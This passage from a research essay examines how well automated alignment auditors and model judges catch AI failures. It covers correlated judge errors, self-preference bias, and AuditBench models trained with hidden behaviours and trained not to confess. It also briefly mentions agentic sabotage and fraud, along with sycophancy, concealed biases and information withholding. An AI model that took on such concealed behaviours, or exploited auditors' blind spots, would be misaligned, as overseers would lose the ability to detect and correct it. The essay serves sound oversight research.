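More recently, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further kinds of failure in AI agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Slater and colleagues cite the work as a use of Petri. People may still have chosen what to test when an automated auditor turns up new failures, since they normally write Petri's scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method in April 2026, reports about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, nearly three times as many as for Sonnet 4.5.

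Automated Capability Discovery is the clearest case of a model choosing its own subjects, and it found failures that its designers had not specified. Lu and colleagues didn't compare these with what a team of people would have found in the same time, or check how many were new to experts. The failures they highlight, such as the unreplaced dog, are mostly curiosities, and the system looks for abilities more than for harmful tendencies. *AlphaPetri*, a proposal to have a model evolve Petri's seeds, reports that a small pilot matched human-written seeds at low cost. That would make seeds cheaper, but it doesn't show that the model can find what people missed.

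Lists of tests written by people also miss things. Anthropic suggests trying new seeds on older models, which misbehave more readily, and dropping ideas that seem unlikely to be informative. This is efficient, but it favours failures that older models already had. An AI auditor that doesn't filter ideas this way might test something its developers would have discarded.

A fair test would plant behaviours in a model without telling the auditor what they were, then count how many it found. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the source of Bloom's ten quirks, lists knowing whether an audit caught everything as one of the two main challenges for audits. Collections of models with hidden behaviours, such as the 56 models in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), make this test possible.

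Suppose the developer plants each of the six facets of sycophancy in a separate copy of a model. An auditor told which facet to look for finds all six. One told only to look for sycophancy finds four, and one told only to look for anything concerning finds two. The first result measures the auditor's skill at testing. The drop from six to four measures how many facets the auditor misses when it has to define sycophancy itself, and the drop from four to two measures how many more it misses when it also has to choose the subject. Bloom's nine out of ten is comparable to the first result, because Bloom was told which quirk to look for.

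Until someone has measured the other two, the developer can use an open-ended audit to add to the plan but not to replace it. Lu and colleagues give similar advice about their own system. The developer would first run scenarios for all six facets, then let two or three different auditors explore freely, read the transcripts that fit no category, and decide whether to add a seventh facet.

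## Separating the model that proposes categories from the models that judge and are judged

A second auditor helps only if it misses different things from the first, and the same is true of using separate models as proposer and judge. Suppose one model proposes the sycophancy categories, judges the conversations and is the target. If it tends to polish essays without mentioning their errors, it may also leave that behaviour out of the categories and fail to flag it when judging.

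### How the roles can be linked

Using three different models doesn't guarantee independence. They may belong to the same family, share much of their training text, or have been trained on one another's outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) cites evidence that judges favour models trained on the judges' own outputs.

Outsiders can't always see these links. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

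| Linked roles | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Proposer and target | The categories leave out the target's faults or reward its habits |
| Proposer and judge | The judge shares the mistake behind a bad criterion, so nothing looks amiss |
| Judge and target | The judge passes failures that it would also commit |

Most research concerns links between the judge and the model being judged. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) includes a small test of the link between proposer and judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted people's preferences using rubrics written by different models. It was right 79.2% of the time with its own rubrics, 78.3% with GPT-5's, 77.5% with a small Qwen model's and 75.9% with no rubric. Gemini may have done best with its own rubrics because they matched its way of judging, or because it writes better ones. Repeating the test with GPT-5 as the judge would help distinguish these explanations.

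### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative than the comparison with random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

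Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a form of kappa (*κ*) that corrects for the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81.3% of the time if they were independent. If they actually agree 90% of the time, *κ* is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Among 130 models, *κ* between models from different developers rose with accuracy, so more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

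These similarities affect scores. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

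A judge model without an answer key tends to accept any mistake it would make itself, such as agreeing with a false claim that it would also rate as true.

### What shared errors mean for panels

Shared errors weaken a panel of judges, as they do a simulated expert panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula for the effective number of raters, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

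Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But nine models also amounted to only about two independent judges on a different task, which was to choose the better of two answers.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers:

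| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six large models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

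Choosing judges from three companies did not make their errors more independent than choosing three from Google. Adding small models did make the errors more independent, but the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A developer should therefore test a panel on conversations with known answers instead of assuming that more variety is better.

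An unusual proposer is more valuable than an unusual judge because the developer pools proposers' suggestions but takes a vote among judges. A weaker model that suggests "silence about errors" fills a gap in the list of categories even if its other nine suggestions are useless, although experts then have to read all ten.

None of these studies measured whether models omit the same categories. If they do, a second proposer helps less. Suppose two proposers each have a 20% chance of missing a category. Both would miss it 4% of the time if their omissions were independent, but 12% of the time if the omissions had a correlation of 0.5. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of search results, rubrics that several models wrote together matched people's choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for rubrics from one model. This gain is small, though agreement with people's choices might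 not reveal a rare but serious omission.

### Judges that favour their own outputs

Self-preference is a more specific problem than shared errors, because the judge treats its own outputs more leniently than other models'. Pombal and colleagues studied whether this happens when judges apply rubrics. Twelve models answered requests and then judged one another's answers, one criterion at a time. For each judge, the researchers calculated

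*R* = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models', *R* is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models, including itself, has an *R* of 1.

The researchers first used criteria that software can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as to pass other models' failed code. This could be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty, *R* was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and it was zero in the group that was easiest to judge.

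For HealthBench's medical criteria, they had no definitive record of which ones each answer met, so they used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as a reference. They compared each judge's scores with this reference, adjusting for the judge's overall leniency. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma-4B scored itself 10.9 points too high.

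These two were the extremes. Five of the 12 judges scored themselves slightly too low, and only one other judge gave itself more than two extra points. Gemma-4B's result may also partly reflect poor judgment, since six other judges overrated it by three to five points. But the reference probably hides some of the bias, because all five families in the study also had a vote in it.

Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria, which deduct points when an answer meets them, and on criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals. It was weaker on criteria about following instructions. The stronger bias on negative criteria matters for the sycophancy rubric because all six facets describe faults. The developer could rephrase them positively, as in "keeps a correct answer when the user objects", but Pombal and colleagues didn't test whether rewording a criterion reduces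 the bias.

Taking a majority vote among judges reduced self-preference without removing it. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed had the same effect, but doing so in an audit could exclude the failures that are hardest to recognize.

The study tests judges that apply rubrics they are given. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and the other criteria came from existing instructions and software tests. The results therefore can't show whether a model would write criteria that favour its own answers.

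Later studies differ on how much self-preference matters. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers without a rubric, so the rubric wasn't the cause. In *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were compared with people's. The model overrated texts by two other OpenAI models about as much as its own, so excluding only the identical model isn't enough.

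However, excluding the whole family did not change the order of the models in that study. *AlienBench* (2026) likewise found that none of four models fell in rank when the judge from its own company was removed from the panel. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no preference for the judge's own family when judges marked exam answers against a rubric that included the official answer. The exam had only 24 questions and the models came from only two families, but the finding makes sense because an official answer leaves the judge less discretion.

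Excluding every model in the target's family from the judging panel has little downside, so a developer has no good reason not to do it. Reference answers should also help a judge score facets such as agreement with false claims, where the developer can tell it which claims are false.

### Do models write tests that favour themselves?

No published experiment seems to have isolated whether a model's criteria favour its own outputs. The nearest evidence concerns test questions. In the main experiment of *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote test texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts ranked the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first.

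To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of judging it, the researchers also scored the translations with an independent program. With this scoring, models had a small advantage on texts they had written, ranking 0.09 to 0.24 places better than on texts by other models. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

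The bias may be weaker in English, where the models' writing is more varied. Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias when they wrote and judged English or Korean chat prompts. GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high, much as it did with Bemba prompts.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, found a similar effect with seven models that wrote questions and answer keys. Compared with tests written by people, a model's own test raised its result by about 10% of the average model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Wrong answers in the key accounted for most of this increase (67% and 80% respectively), because a model often repeats the same mistake when it takes the test. The rest came from the model's choice of topics and writing style.

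A rubric can contain the same kind of mistake. If a model has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe to combine, it may write a criterion that rewards saying so, and then meet that criterion when it is evaluated. Yuan and colleagues brought the bias close to zero by having several models correct one another's answer keys, rephrase one another's questions and share topic ideas. They also gave less weight to tests whose results disagreed with the rest.

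*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) found no systematic bias. It used different groups of models to build two sets of coding tasks, then tested both groups, and other models that had built neither set, on all the tasks. The model rankings from the two sets had a correlation above 0.9. Tests of whether code works and is secure depend less on subjective judgment than a sycophancy rubric does, so this result may not carry over to such rubrics.

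### A crossed design

A developer can test for biased criteria by having two models write categories and scoring both models with both sets:

1. Give models A and B the same definition of sycophancy, and have each write a set of categories without seeing any outputs.
2. Run both models on the same prompts, which neither of them wrote.
3. Have a third model, from another family, judge every output with each set, without knowing who wrote what.

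Suppose the scores for candour, out of 100, are as follows:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| A's categories | 82 | 76 |
| B's categories | 74 | 80 |

Each model comes first under its own categories. The size of this effect is the interaction:

(82 − 74) − (76 − 80) = 12 points

Target A gains 8 points when the developer switches from B's categories to A's, while target B loses 4. If A's categories were only more lenient, both targets would gain equally and the interaction would be zero. Both targets average 78 across the two sets, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer either target.

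The interaction doesn't show whose categories are at fault. The developer can find out by adding a set written by people. If A scores 73 and B scores 79 under that set, B leads by 6 points, as it does under its own categories. All 12 points would then come from A's categories, assuming the human set is sound.

One set of criteria from each author isn't enough, because the same model writes different criteria each time. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) found that scores varied about four times as much between newly generated rubrics as between repeated judgments with the same rubric. Suppose the gap between the two targets has a standard deviation of 8 points across sets. With one set from each author, the interaction has a standard error of 8 × √2, or about 11 points, so a result of 12 points could easily be chance. With eight sets from each,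 the standard error falls to 4 points, and the 95% interval for the same result is roughly 3 to 21.

The judge may also be linked to one of the authors, for example if it trained on A's outputs. The developer should therefore repeat the scoring with another judge and have people score a sample.

The crossed design can't detect a blind spot that both proposers share. Suppose neither A nor B writes a category for silence about errors. Target A points out unnoticed errors 40% of the time and target B 90% of the time, but all four scores in the table stay the same. If 78 is each target's correct average on the other five facets, adding the sixth would give A (5 × 78 + 40) / 6 = 71.7 and B (5 × 78 + 90) / 6 = 80. The developer would have called the two models equal when B was clearly better. An interaction of zero wouldn't rule out a shared blind spot, since two proposers with identical omissions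 might well produce one.

### Bringing in people

Finding blind spots that the models share requires a source of categories outside the models. One possibility is a *reserve set* of categories that people write and keep secret from everyone who proposes categories or trains the target. Like any reference set, it can show what the proposers missed.

A reserve set can also show whether developers have trained a model to do well on the categories they know about. For example, training might raise a model's score from 75 to 90 on those categories but only from 68 to 70 on the reserve set.

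The main drawback is the experts' time the set requires. The set also becomes less useful as people learn what it contains. Even scoring can reveal its contents, because a developer who uses a company's hosted model as the judge has to send that company the secret categories. Using human judges, or a model that runs on the developer's own computers, avoids this but may cost more or give less accurate scores.

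Outside reviewers can look for gaps that the developer's own experts share. In Kohli's study, the effective number of independent raters was 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models, which suggests that people's errors overlap less than the models' errors do. Choosing reviewers from different fields helps, as it does with the expert panel. The reviewers also need access to transcripts and rejected categories, which the developer may not want to share.

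### Models with hidden behaviours

The remaining option is to test the auditor on models in which someone else has planted faults. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, is the main resource for this. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

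The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that showed it and others on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that the target had a planted behaviour, but not which one. After each attempt it made ten guesses, and another model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts per target with each set of tools.

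| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Many suggested openings for the target to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

By comparison, Bloom distinguished nine of ten quirky models from ordinary ones when given the quirk to look for. The two results come from different models and methods, but they are consistent with the idea that finding an unnamed behaviour is much harder than confirming a named one. The agent's task was still easier than a real audit, because in a real audit nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

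Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged across tools, the agent found the planted behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The tools that helped most overall gave little or no benefit on the hardest type, so a developer who tested an auditor on only one type could badly misjudge the auditor.

With ordinary chat, the agent reliably identified sycophancy in the form of flattery, which shows up in almost any conversation, but it recognized deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts. With Petri's summaries this rose to 41, but the agent's success at finding a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 to 37. It spent many of its remaining questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it had hardly ever raised on its own. Petri's standard scenarios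 had influenced which categories the agent chose as well as supplying evidence.

An agent can also miss a new category by applying a familiar one. Petri's summaries clearly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent labelled this sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

Repeating an audit is a poor remedy for such failures. On one type of model, the agent with ordinary chat found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. At that rate, five more attempts would together have a 28% chance of finding it. With suggested openings for the target's answers, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

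Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models, so a newer auditor would probably find more. But newer models' training data may include material about AuditBench, including its public list of behaviours. A developer who wants a fair test should have a separate team plant new behaviours and keep them secret, which takes expertise, computing power and a model the team can train. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally.

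Planted behaviours are also ones that somebody has already thought of. An auditor that finds all 14 has shown that it can find behaviours people can imagine and deliberately train into a model, but it may still miss a fault that every expert and every proposer has missed. The separate team can reduce this problem by planting behaviours from past incidents that developers had not anticipated.
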